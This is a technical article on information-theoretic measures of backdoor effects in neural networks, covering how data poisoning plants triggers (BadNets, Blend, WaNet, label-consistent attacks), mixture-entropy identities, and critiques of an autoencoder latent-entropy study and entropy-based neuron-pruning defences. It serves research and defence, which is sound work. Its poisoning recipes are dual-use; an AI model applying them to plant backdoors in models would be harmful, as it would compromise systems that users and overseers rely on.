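# Information-theoretic measures of backdoor effects in neural networks

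## Backdoors, hidden representations and the measures applied to them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that produces behaviour an attacker has chosen when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose the rule. Attackers usually install a backdoor by tampering with the training data. Most experiments concern image classifiers, but backdoors also affect other kinds of model. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) derived upper and lower bounds on the performance of a backdoored model, and their theory extends to diffusion models and large language models.

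A trigger that changes a network's output must first change the activations in its inner layers. Researchers have tried to measure that change with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Its measures, including entropy, mutual information and a family of divergences, do not always rise and fall together. A value for any of them is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs and networks are being compared.

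### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A clean network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers classified the digits with 99.5% accuracy. To plant the backdoor, the attacker copies a random share of the training images and gives each copy a new label and one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark. For instance, a 1 with the pixel is labelled "5". The attacker then trains the same network on the originals and the copies together.

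Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ordered pairs of digits. On clean test images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and in some cases slightly lower. On triggered images, at most 0.09% failed to receive the attacker's label. Later experiments usually send every triggered input to a single target class, a design called all-to-one.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only images whose true class is a different one:

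Pr[ f(g(x)) = target class, given that the true class of x is not the target class ],

where f is the model and g adds the trigger. The restriction makes a small difference. With ten equal classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger scores 0% under this rule and 10% without it.

The poisoning rate, ρ, is the share of training examples that carry the trigger, and the percentage a paper reports is not always equal to it. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to an intact training set, so copying 10% of the images gives a ρ of about 9.1%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, altered the original images instead, adding the trigger to 10% of every class and relabelling all of those images as class 0. For an attack that leaves the labels unchanged, their "10%" is a share of the target class only, which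 makes ρ 1% in a balanced ten-class data set.

Training picks up the trigger because the poisoned images have the wrong labels. If a picture of a truck is labeled "bird", the trigger is the only feature that predicts the label. When Turner and colleagues instead put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack failed. Even at 25% poisoning, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The images' ordinary features were already enough to predict the correct label, so training did little to associate the trigger with it.

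Four attacks recur in the work on hidden representations:

- BadNets overwrites a small part of the image with a fixed, visible patch.
- Blend mixes a pattern k into the whole image x, as αk + (1−α)x. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced it with a Hello Kitty picture and a square of random noise as patterns, and kept the blend ratio α low in the training data so that people would overlook the pattern.
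- WaNet adds no pattern and instead bends the image slightly along a smooth, fixed warping field. In a test with human inspectors, Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, found that 38.6% of the warped images fooled people, against 8.7% of images with a patch.
- The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues puts the trigger only on images of the target class, and first perturbs those images so that their content is hard to classify. To a human eye every label stays correct.

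### What a latent representation is

A neural network computes in layers. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer i takes the vector from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The entries of aᵢ are the activations of the layer's neurons, and the whole vector is the latent representation of the input at that layer, Z. Some papers use the term for only one layer. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the output of the layer just before the final linear one, which is a vector of 512 numbers in the MNIST network above. This choice makes sense because the final layer computes the class probabilities from this vector alone, so any effect of the trigger on the prediction must be present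 in it.

Sometimes a backdoor's effect is visible from simply inspecting the activations. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a traffic-sign detector, averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer over clean and over triggered images, and found three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was present. The other neurons hardly differed between the two sets. In the MNIST network, filters dedicated to the trigger appeared as early as the first layer, but they found no such filters in the traffic-sign network. The visibility of the effect therefore depends on the layer, and a trigger may not always produce such a clear pattern.

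Each image yields one vector Z, so a set of images yields a set of vectors. The measures below describe the probability distribution from which these vectors are drawn.

### The measures

Most of the examples use an invented neuron that is either active or silent. It is active for 10% of clean inputs and 50% of triggered ones, so its distribution over (active, silent) is Q = (0.1, 0.9) on clean inputs and P = (0.5, 0.5) on triggered ones. All logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). The definitions are standard, and *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues, 2018) gives most of them together.

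Entropy is the average uncertainty of a discrete random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

The neuron's entropy is −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325 nats on clean inputs. On triggered inputs it rises to ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for a two-state variable.

Differential entropy is the analogue for a continuous variable with density f:

h(Z) = −∫ f(z) ln f(z) dz.

An activation distributed uniformly over an interval of length 2 has a differential entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The entropy is 0 for length 1 and −0.693 for length ½. Differential entropy can therefore be negative, and it depends on the scale of the activations.

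The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. For the neuron, D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.511 nats. In the opposite direction, D(Q‖P) = 0.368 nats. The measure is asymmetric, so a paper has to give the order. It can also be infinite. Suppose the neuron were silent on every clean input, like an idealised version of the trigger detectors in the traffic-sign network. Then q = 0 for the active state, and D(P‖Q) has no finite value, although D(Q‖P) is still only 0.693.

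The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

Here M = (0.3, 0.7), the two KL terms are 0.087 and 0.116, and their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.102 nats. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the divergence. Its maximum is ln 2, which it reaches when the two distributions have no outcome in common.

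Total variation (TV) distance uses no logarithm:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. For the neuron it is 0.4, because the probability of the event "active" is 50% under one distribution and 10% under the other.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowledge of another:

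I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U|V) = Σ p(u,v) ln [p(u,v)/(p(u)p(v))].

H(U|V) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about U that remains once V is known. The second form expresses mutual information as a KL divergence from the joint distribution to the distribution that U and V would have if they were independent.

In the poisoned training set of Liu and colleagues, 10% of the images in each of ten equal classes are triggered and moved to class 0. Let B be 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one, and let Y be the label in the training set. The uncertainty about B is then H(B) = 0.325 nats. Images with any label other than 0 are all clean, so those labels leave no uncertainty about B. Label 0 covers 19% of the training set, of which 10 percentage points are triggered images and 9 are clean. This nearly even split leaves 0.692 nats of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty across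 all labels is 0.19 × 0.692 = 0.131 nats, so I(B;Y) = 0.325 − 0.131 = 0.194 nats. Liu and colleagues give the exact value as 0.1936.

These quantities can be computed directly for discrete variables with known probabilities, but they are hard to estimate from a finite set of images when the variables are hundreds of continuous activations.

### Three comparisons

Studies of backdoors apply these measures to quite different pairs of things, and the results are easy to confuse.

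One option is to keep the backdoored network fixed and compare its activations on clean images with its activations on the same images with the trigger added. Iwahana and colleagues use the simplest version of this comparison, the difference between a neuron's activation with and without the trigger, averaged over images. This is known as the trigger-activated change. Because both measurements come from the same network, each neuron can be compared directly with itself.

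However, a trigger also disturbs a network that has no backdoor. In one of the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, a yellow square on the sign lowered the accuracy of a clean network from 90.0% to 82.0%. In a backdoored network, trained to give such signs a random wrong label, the same square lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. The backdoor clearly accounts for most of the second drop, but the first shows that part of any shift in Z may come from the changed pixels rather than the backdoor. Only the same measurement on a clean network can show how large that part is.

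Alternatively, one can keep the inputs fixed and compare a clean model with a backdoored one, which bears directly on the effects of the poisoned training. But when two networks are trained separately, a neuron in one has no particular relation to the neuron in the same position in the other, and the overall size of their activations can differ. Two clean networks with different random starting weights would also differ on most of these measures, so a single pair of models is weak evidence about backdoors. A convincing comparison needs several clean and several backdoored networks.

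The remaining option is to follow one model through training, as Liu and colleagues did for 120 epochs. Representations change a great deal during training even without a trigger in the data, so a rise or fall over time has to be compared with a reference. For this they used the classes in the same network that the attacker had not targeted.

A finding from one of these comparisons may not hold in another. For example, the triggered inputs can have lower entropy than the clean inputs, while the two groups pooled have higher entropy than the clean inputs alone. A short derivation shows how both can be true.

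### Clean and triggered inputs as a mixture

Take a set of inputs in which a share ρ carries the trigger, with B marking the trigger as before. Let f₀ be the density of Z for clean inputs and f₁ its density for triggered ones. The density of Z over the whole set is then a weighted sum, or mixture:

f(z) = (1−ρ)f₀(z) + ρf₁(z).

Lee (2026), in *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions*, derives the entropy of any such mixture by writing the joint entropy of Z and B in two ways. Start with B. The joint density is the probability of B times the density of Z given B, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

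h(Z,B) = H(B) + h(Z|B), where h(Z|B) = (1−ρ)h(Z|B=0) + ρh(Z|B=1).

Now start with Z, whose density multiplies the probability of B given Z. The same step gives

h(Z,B) = h(Z) + H(B|Z).

The two right-hand sides are equal, hence h(Z) = h(Z|B) + H(B) − H(B|Z). The last two terms are the mutual information between Z and B, and the identity follows:

h(Z) = (1−ρ)h(Z|B=0) + ρh(Z|B=1) + I(Z;B).

The entropy of the pooled activations is the average entropy within the two groups plus the information the activations carry about the trigger. The derivation assumes only that the entropies exist and are finite, so f₀ and f₁ can otherwise have any shape.

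The discrete version applies to the on-off neuron. At ρ = 0.1, the neuron is active for 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% of all inputs, which gives an entropy of 0.405 nats. The average entropy within the groups is 0.9 × 0.325 + 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.362 nats. The difference, 0.043 nats, is the mutual information between the neuron's state and the presence of the trigger.

How large can that last term become? Since H(B|Z) cannot be negative, I(Z;B) cannot exceed H(B), and H(B) depends on ρ alone:

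| Share of triggered inputs, ρ | Ceiling on I(Z;B), in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.199 |
| 10% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.693 |

Lee also shows that the term is zero exactly when clean and triggered inputs have the same distribution of activations, and that it reaches H(B) exactly when Z is enough to determine without error whether the trigger was present. A hidden layer computes Z from the input, so Z cannot carry more information about the trigger than the input does. For a Blend attack at ρ = 0.1, Liu and colleagues estimated that the images carry 0.3208 nats of information about the trigger, just under the maximum, H(B), of 0.3251 nats.

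The ρ in this formula is the share of triggered inputs in the set used to measure Z, which may differ from the poisoning rate in training. If an experimenter tests a model on equal numbers of clean and triggered images, I(Z;B) can be at most ln 2, however few poisoned examples the model was trained on. In that balanced case, I(Z;B) equals the JS divergence between f₀ and f₁, so the JS divergence is also at most ln 2.

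Melbourne and colleagues proved a tighter bound. For two groups it reads

I(Z;B) ≤ TV(f₀, f₁) × H(B).

For the on-off neuron, the bound is 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.130 nats, well above the true value of 0.043 but far below the general ceiling. For two bell curves of equal width whose means lie one standard deviation apart, the TV distance is 0.383, and at ρ = 0.1 the trigger term cannot exceed 0.124 nats.

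The ceiling also means that the trigger term is a poor measure of distance. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017) point out in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* that the upper bound on a mixture's entropy becomes exact once the components no longer overlap, and that this bound does not depend on where their centres lie. After a trigger has moved its inputs into a separate cluster, moving that cluster ten times further away adds nothing to the entropy.

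The identity also settles the apparent contradiction about pooled inputs. Subtract the entropy of the clean group from both sides:

h(Z) − h(Z|B=0) = ρ[h(Z|B=1) − h(Z|B=0)] + I(Z;B).

If a single activation is normally distributed on both clean and triggered inputs, with the triggered distribution half as wide as the clean one and far from it, the triggered group's entropy is lower by ln 2 = 0.693 nats. When a fraction ρ = 0.1 of the inputs are triggered, this difference subtracts 0.069 nats from the pooled entropy, but the separation between the groups adds 0.325. The pooled entropy is therefore 0.256 nats higher than the entropy on clean inputs alone.

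In a whole layer, however, differences in spread can easily outweigh the trigger term, because they accumulate across neurons while the trigger term's upper bound stays the same. Suppose that triggered activations have the same distribution as clean ones except that they are 10% narrower in each of 512 coordinates. Their entropy is then 53.9 nats lower. At ρ = 0.1, this lowers the pooled entropy by 5.4 nats, more than sixteen times the most that the separation of the two groups could add. A change of several nats in the entropy of a large layer therefore comes almost entirely from the spread of activations within the groups, and reveals very little about how well the layer separates triggered inputs from clean ones.

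## The joint entropy of an autoencoder's latent space

*Effect of backdoor attacks over the complexity of the latent space distribution* (Chacón and Najafirad, 2020; some listings give Chacon and Rad) was an early attempt to measure the entropy of a whole hidden layer. The layer had only five units, few enough to estimate the joint distribution of all its activations. The entropy was 27% higher in a network trained on partly triggered images than in one trained on clean images. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because this kind of entropy depends on the coordinates and the two networks had no common coordinate system.

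### An autoencoder trained on stamped digits

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input into a short vector called the latent representation, Z. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from Z. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so it needs no labels.

Chacón and Najafirad flattened each MNIST digit into 784 pixel values. Their encoder reduced these to 64 numbers and then to 5, and the decoder expanded the 5 back to 64 and then to 784. No layer applied a non-linear function, so each of the five latent coordinates is a weighted sum of pixels. They trained the autoencoder for 100 epochs.

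They trained a baseline model on the original images and a second model on a copy with a rectangle added to the bottom right of every 0. Zeros make up about a tenth of MNIST, so the poisoning rate ρ was about 10%. They then estimated the latent distributions of clean images in the baseline model, the altered copy in the second model, and clean images in the second model. The last case matches the situation of a defender who receives a suspect model and has only clean data to test it with.

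They call the second model backdoored, but the term applies only loosely. Without a classifier, the attacker had no label to impose and there was no attack success rate to measure. Turner and colleagues had found that, even in a classifier, stamping only the images of the target class hardly works. The experiment measured how stamped training images change an autoencoder's latent space, but did not test whether the model had learned a hidden rule that the rectangle activates.

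### Copulas and the D-vine

A simple histogram is awkward even in five dimensions, because ten bins per axis give 100,000 cells, far more than the 5,000 images in the sample that Chacón and Najafirad describe. They instead used the vine copula autoencoder, which Tagasovska, Ackerer and Vatter (2019) introduced in *Copulas as High-Dimensional Generative Models* to generate images.

A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from how each behaves alone. To obtain it, replace each latent coordinate zₖ by uₖ = Fₖ(zₖ), the probability that the coordinate takes a value no higher than zₖ. Each uₖ has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original coordinate. The joint distribution of the u's is the copula. If c is its density, Sklar's theorem gives the density of Z as

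f(z) = c(u₁, …, u₅) × f₁(z₁) × … × f₅(z₅),

where f₁ to f₅ are the marginal densities, those of the single coordinates. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging over Z and changing the sign then gives the joint entropy:

h(Z) = h(Z₁) + … + h(Z₅) − T, where T is the average of ln c(u₁, …, u₅).

T measures the total dependence between the coordinates. Like mutual information, it is a KL divergence from the joint distribution to an independent one, so it is never negative and is zero only when the coordinates are independent. For two coordinates, T is their mutual information. Ma and Sun (2008) proved this equality in *Mutual information is copula entropy* and named −T the copula entropy.

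Two coordinates that each follow a standard normal distribution have an entropy of 1.419 nats each. If their correlation is 0.8, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.511 nats, so their joint entropy is 2.838 − 0.511 = 2.327 nats.

A copula of five variables is still hard to fit directly. A vine builds it out of copulas for two variables at a time, and a D-vine does so by placing the variables in a line. With four coordinates the density is

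c = c₁₂ × c₂₃ × c₃₄ × c₁₃|₂ × c₂₄|₃ × c₁₄|₂₃.

The first three factors link neighbours in the line. The factor c₁₃|₂ describes whatever dependence remains between coordinates 1 and 3 once coordinate 2 is known, and c₁₄|₂₃ does the same for the two ends of the line given the two coordinates between them. Five coordinates need 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 such pairs. Each pair contributes its own term to the total dependence. For the four-coordinate vine,

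T = I(Z₁;Z₂) + I(Z₂;Z₃) + I(Z₃;Z₄) + I(Z₁;Z₃|Z₂) + I(Z₂;Z₄|Z₃) + I(Z₁;Z₄|Z₂,Z₃),

where I(Z₁;Z₃|Z₂) is the mutual information between coordinates 1 and 3 that remains, on average, when coordinate 2 is known.

The software fits the neighbouring pairs first and uses them to compute the conditional values for the next pairs. Four coordinates have 12 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one, and five have 60. If every factor were exact, all the orders would give the same density. But the fitted vine uses the same copula for c₁₃|₂ at every value of coordinate 2, so the order may affect the result.

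Tagasovska and colleagues showed why the flexibility matters with an invented three-variable data set. Two variables were independent, and the third was roughly the distance from the origin to the point they define. A vine built from normal copulas captured almost no dependence, because the correlations were close to zero. A non-parametric vine with both its levels of pairs reproduced the curved surface on which the data lay. On photographs of house numbers, the vine also generated more realistic images than a variational autoencoder, which assumes that the latent coordinates are independent and normal. The vine's Fréchet inception distance was 0.167 and the variational model's was 0.205, where lower is better. However, these results concern generated samples, so they are weak evidence of how accurate an entropy computed from the fitted density will be.

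### The reported rise

Chacón and Najafirad computed the KL divergence as D(P‖Q), with the baseline distribution as P and each of the other two in turn as Q. They obtained these values:

| Model and images | Entropy | Change from baseline | D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, clean images | 0.4225 | | |
| Backdoored, stamped zeros | 0.5370 | +27.1% | 2.1449 |
| Backdoored, clean images | 0.4811 | +13.9% | 2.5948 |

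They took the rise in entropy as a sign that the trigger makes the input data more complex.

They trained one model of each kind and report no repeated runs or error bars. For five normally distributed coordinates, an entropy estimated from 5,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.022 nats, and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.032 nats. If the table is in nats, the rise of 0.1145 is 3.6 times the standard error of the difference. The choice of images alone probably does not explain the rise, but the random starting weights of the two networks might.

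### The trigger in generated digits

The authors also used the fitted distribution to generate digits. They passed clean images through the backdoored encoder, fitted the vine to the resulting codes, drew new codes from it and decoded them. The rectangle appeared in the generated images although none of the images used for the fit contained it. It appeared in zeros and in digits that had never carried it in training. The authors describe 0, 5 and 7 as sensitive to the attack and attribute this to curves that the three digits share.

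This is not very surprising in a linear decoder, where the brightness of each pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the five latent coordinates. During training the decoder learned to brighten the corner for the codes of zeros, so any other code that lies partly in the same direction brightens it too. Some overlap is close to inevitable with only five coordinates for ten digits.

This is the more persuasive half of the study. The rectangle can only have come from weights learned from the stamped images, and no choice of coordinates can remove it from the output. But the evidence consists of example images, with no count of how often the rectangle appeared, and it covers only one trigger on one data set. Also, the model in this test produces the trigger rather than responding to it.

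### Which entropy the figures could be

Chacón and Najafirad give neither a formula for the entropy nor the base of the logarithm. Some arithmetic narrows the options, but checking the calculation would require their code, which they link to on GitHub.

The three figures cannot be copula entropies as Ma and Sun defined them, because all three are positive and Ma (2025), in *Copula Entropy*, lists non-positivity among the properties of the measure. An ordinary discrete entropy over the evaluation grid does not fit the figures either. The authors evaluated the copula at 50 points per dimension, and every coordinate of a copula is uniform, so one coordinate alone has an entropy of ln 50 = 3.91 nats on the grid. The joint entropy of all five coordinates cannot be lower than that.

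The figures are consistent with a differential entropy of the activations. Five independent normal coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.263 have a joint entropy of 0.4225 nats, and that standard deviation is plausible for a small network. The figures might also be T, the copula entropy with its sign reversed, or a grid entropy divided by its maximum, 5 ln 50 = 19.6 nats.

The choice affects even the direction of the result. If the table gives T, the stamped data made the coordinates more dependent, and for fixed marginals more dependence means a *lower* joint entropy. The paper's description of its pairwise plots of the coordinates hints at this reading. It calls the baseline more widely spread and the backdoored latent space "highly concentrated in some particular areas". On a common scale, a more concentrated distribution has lower entropy, so the description fits poorly with a 27%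 rise in entropy. It would fit a rise in T, because dependence concentrates the copula density. But the plots might mislead, since a few distant points can stretch the axes and make the bulk of the data look concentrated. Differential entropy is still the most natural reading of "latent space entropy", though it is hardly certain.

### Two encoders without a common coordinate system

If the figures are differential entropies in nats, the comparison between the two models has a more basic problem. Multiplying the five latent coordinates of a linear autoencoder by any invertible matrix A, and the decoder's input by the inverse of A, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) gives rotations and scalings as examples of such changes. Training for accurate reconstruction does not favour any of these versions, so the outcome depends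 on the starting weights and the path of the optimiser.

Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, shows how arbitrary the coordinates are in practice. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, ordered by variance and at right angles to each other. A linear autoencoder finds the subspace spanned by the leading directions, but not the directions themselves. Plaut trained one on MNIST with 16 latent coordinates, and its weights looked entirely different from the first 16 principal directions. Decomposing the weights recovered the directions approximately, but seven had the opposite sign.

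The effect on entropy follows from the rule for changing variables. The matrix A expands volumes by a factor |det A|, so the density at the new point Az is f(z)/|det A|. Taking minus the average logarithm gives

h(AZ) = h(Z) + ln|det A|.

The joint entropy rises from 0.4225 to 0.5370, an increase of 0.1145 nats. Stretching each of the five latent axes by a factor s adds 5 ln s to the joint entropy, so s = e^(0.1145/5) = 1.023 would account for the increase. An encoder whose outputs were 2.3% larger along every axis would produce the whole effect even if the data contained no trigger.

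The percentage is even less informative than the difference. Doubling the latent coordinates of both models adds 5 ln 2 = 3.466 nats to each entropy, giving 3.888 and 4.003, and reduces the rise from 27% to 2.9%. Shrinking both sets of coordinates by a tenth instead gives entropies of −0.104 and 0.010, for which a percentage change is meaningless.

*PCAE* (2026) explains that adding a uniform penalty on the squared weights restricts this freedom to rotations and reflections. For those, |det A| = 1, so the differential entropy no longer depends on which solution the training reaches. Chacón and Najafirad mention no such penalty in describing their training.

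The other readings of the table avoid only part of the problem. Stretching single axes does not change the copula, a property that *MIND* (2021) uses to estimate mutual information. But A can also mix the axes. For example, if two independent normal coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives each new coordinate a variance of 2.5, and their correlation becomes 0.6. T rises from zero to 0.223 nats, while the joint entropy does not change. If the published figures are values of T, an arbitrary rotation could account for a difference of the reported size. A grid entropy of the copula has the same weakness.

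### The comparison within one encoder

One comparison in the table does not have this defect. The same backdoored encoder processed the stamped and clean data, so any A is the same for both and ln|det A| cancels in the difference between their entropies. The entropy was 0.5370 nats with the rectangles and 0.4811 nats without them, a difference of 0.0559 nats.

This difference is easy to interpret because the encoder is linear. If the rectangle covers only pixels that are dark in the original zeros, stamping adds the same pixel values to each zero, and the encoder shifts all their codes by the same vector. This shift does not change the entropy of the zeros' codes, and the codes of the other nine digits do not move. In the mixture identity for pooled entropy, B now marks whether the digit is a zero. The entropies within the two groups stay fixed, so the change in pooled entropy equals the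 change in I(Z;B), which can be at most about 0.325 nats when a tenth of the images are zeros.

On this account, the 0.0559 nats measure how much easier the rectangle makes it to tell zeros from other digits using the five coordinates. This is a real effect of the trigger on the latent space, and its size is reasonable. But it is less than twice the standard error of 0.032 nats for two independent samples. If both measurements used the same images, part of the error would cancel and the evidence would be somewhat stronger.

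### Why the KL divergence is larger on clean data

Without the rectangles, the backdoored model's entropy falls from 0.5370 to 0.4811, closer to the baseline's, but its KL divergence from the baseline rises from 2.1449 to 2.5948. If the divergence mainly measured the effect of the trigger, removing the trigger should have reduced it.

Chacón and Najafirad presume that the increase comes from showing the backdoored model data it had not seen before. This can apply only to the zeros, because the attack left the other nine digits untouched and those images look just like the ones in the model's training set. The zeros differ from their training versions only by the missing rectangle.

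A simpler explanation is that the two encoders use different coordinates. Applying the same invertible transformation to both distributions leaves their KL divergence unchanged, but here each encoder applies its own. Suppose that one coordinate in the baseline has a mean of 1.14 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the second model represents it with the opposite sign, so its mean is −1.14. The divergence between two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 is half the squared distance between their means, here 2.28²/2 = 2.6 nats. This matches the larger of the published values, even though the two models contain the same information and have the same entropy. Nonzero means in the latent coordinates are to be expected in this network because its inputs are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative, and the paper's equations include no centring step.

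When a mismatch of this kind dominates, moving a tenth of the codes can bring the two distributions closer or further apart, depending on the direction. A larger value on clean data is therefore compatible with the coordinate explanation but doesn't prove it. If the comparison used only the copulas, stretching an axis would have no effect, but a change of sign or a mixing of axes could still produce a large divergence.

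A second clean autoencoder with different starting weights would have been the obvious control. If its entropy differed from the baseline's by a tenth of a nat, or its KL divergence from the baseline was around 2, the published differences between models would not be evidence of the trigger's effect. One could also find the linear map that best converts one model's codes into the other's and apply it before computing the divergence.

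### The memory cost of the grid

The authors stress that memory limits the method. Training the autoencoder and estimating the vine for 5,000 images took no more than a couple of minutes on two graphics processors, but evaluating the fitted distribution on the grid required a lot of memory. Fifty points in each of five dimensions make 50⁵ = 312.5 million points, and the resulting matrices took up about 20 gigabytes per distribution, so three distributions required at least 60 gigabytes. At the same resolution, a sixth coordinate would multiply the number of points by 50 and bring each distribution to roughly 1,000 gigabytes.

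However, the grid is avoidable. A fitted vine gives the density at any point, and entropy is the average of −ln f(z) over the distribution, so it can be estimated by drawing a few thousand codes from the vine and averaging −ln f(z) over them. This takes a few thousand density evaluations instead of 312.5 million. The same approach works for D(P‖Q), by averaging ln p(z) − ln q(z) over codes drawn from P. Sampling also removes the error from replacing an integral with a coarse grid, though any error in the fitted density remains.

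The size of the vine then limits the method, because the number of pairs grows as d(d−1)/2, from 10 for five coordinates to 130,816 for a layer of 512. Tagasovska and colleagues reduced the computation by stopping after five levels and treating all later pairs as independent. For the 100 latent coordinates of their face images, this meant fitting 485 pairs instead of 4,950. *Learning Nonparametric High-Dimensional Generative Models* (2023) points out that a truncated vine misses part of the dependence. If the fitted pairs are accurate, this makes the estimate of T too low and that of the joint entropy too high. In *Amortized Vine Copulas for High-Dimensional Density and Information Estimation*, Safaai (2026) describes classical vine methods as potentially demanding to compute, and proposes training a single model of two-variable dependence and reusing it throughout the vine.

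## The entropy and divergence of single neurons

The entropies in Chacón and Najafirad's study depended on the scale of each encoder's coordinates. For a single neuron, subtracting the mean of its activations and dividing by their standard deviation before computing the entropy removes this dependence. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, used this step in entropy-based pruning (EP), a defence that removes neurons with unusually low standardised entropy. Their second defence, BNP, removes neurons according to a KL divergence and needs only a few clean images. Both defences worked against most of the attacks they tried, but even their own results do not justify calling the underlying pattern "attack-invariant", as they do.

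### Neurons that respond to the trigger

The idea of removing particular neurons is older. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) showed that a backdoored face-recognition network had neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. It proposed removing the dormant neurons until accuracy on clean images fell below a set limit. In all three networks tested, attack success dropped sharply once enough neurons had been removed.

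Zheng and colleagues call a neuron a backdoor neuron if deleting it lowers the network's loss on triggered images with their correct labels by more than a threshold. A defender cannot run this test without the trigger, so the two defences look for a statistical sign of these neurons.

A neuron here is one channel of a convolutional layer. For each image, it produces a grid with one value per position. EP uses the largest value in the grid before the non-linear function is applied, which the authors call the pre-activation. They avoid the values after that function because the common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, which distorts the distribution.

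Their central assumption is that each neuron's pre-activations over the poisoned training set follow a mixture of two Gaussians (normal distributions):

φ ~ (1−ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²).

The first component describes clean inputs and the second describes inputs with the trigger. In a benign neuron the two components have almost the same mean and variance, so the mixture is close to a single Gaussian, whereas in a backdoor neuron the means are far apart. The authors base this assumption on observation, including plots of selected neurons in a backdoored ResNet-18 (a standard image classifier with residual connections), and state that their methods work only if it holds.

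Even benign neurons are only approximately Gaussian. If the values at each position were Gaussian and independent across positions, the maximum over many positions would approach a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed and has a standardised entropy 0.09 nats below the Gaussian's. This distortion matters less for EP because EP compares each neuron with others in its layer, which all share it.

### Why a Gaussian has the highest entropy

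Take any density f with variance σ², and let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of g is a quadratic function of z, so its average depends only on the mean and variance. It is therefore the same under f as under g, and

D(f‖g) = ∫ f ln f − ∫ f ln g = −h(f) + h(g).

KL divergence is never negative, so h(f) cannot exceed h(g) = ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is 1.419 nats at a variance of 1. A standardised neuron's entropy falls short of this maximum by exactly its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian, so the shortfall measures how non-Gaussian the neuron is.

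### Raw entropy rises and standardised entropy falls

Suppose that a backdoor neuron follows N(0,1) on clean inputs and N(6,1) on triggered ones, with ρ = 0.1. Each group has an entropy of 1.419 nats. The pooled entropy is 0.323 nats higher, which by the mixture identity is the information the neuron carries about the trigger.

The separation also increases the variance, from 1 to

1 + ρ(1−ρ) × 6² = 1 + 0.09 × 36 = 4.24.

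Dividing by the new standard deviation, 2.059, lowers the entropy by ln 2.059 = 0.722 nats. The standardised entropy is therefore 1.742 − 0.722 = 1.020 nats, or 0.399 below the Gaussian maximum.

| Quantity, in nats except the variance | ρ = 10% | ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled variance | 4.24 | 1.36 |
| Raw entropy | 1.742 | 1.474 |
| Change from clean inputs alone | +0.323 | +0.055 |
| Standardised entropy | 1.020 | 1.322 |
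| Difference from the Gaussian maximum | −0.399 | −0.097 |

So the same trigger raises one entropy and lowers the other. Two papers may therefore be describing the same effect even if one reports higher entropy in a backdoored network and the other reports lower entropy.

Once the groups have separated, moving them further apart still changes the standardised entropy but not the raw entropy. Moving the triggered group from 6 to 12 increases the shortfall from 0.399 to 0.993 nats.

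Zheng and colleagues use the wrong mean and standard deviation in one formula. Their first corollary states that backdoor neurons have lower entropy after standardisation, but it uses the symbols they had defined as the mean and standard deviation on clean data. In the example these are 0 and 1, so standardising with them changes nothing, and the backdoor neuron keeps the *higher* entropy of 1.742. The corollary needs the mean and standard deviation of the mixture itself. Zheng and colleagues describe scaling the distribution to unit variance, which suggests that they meant this.

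### Entropy-based pruning

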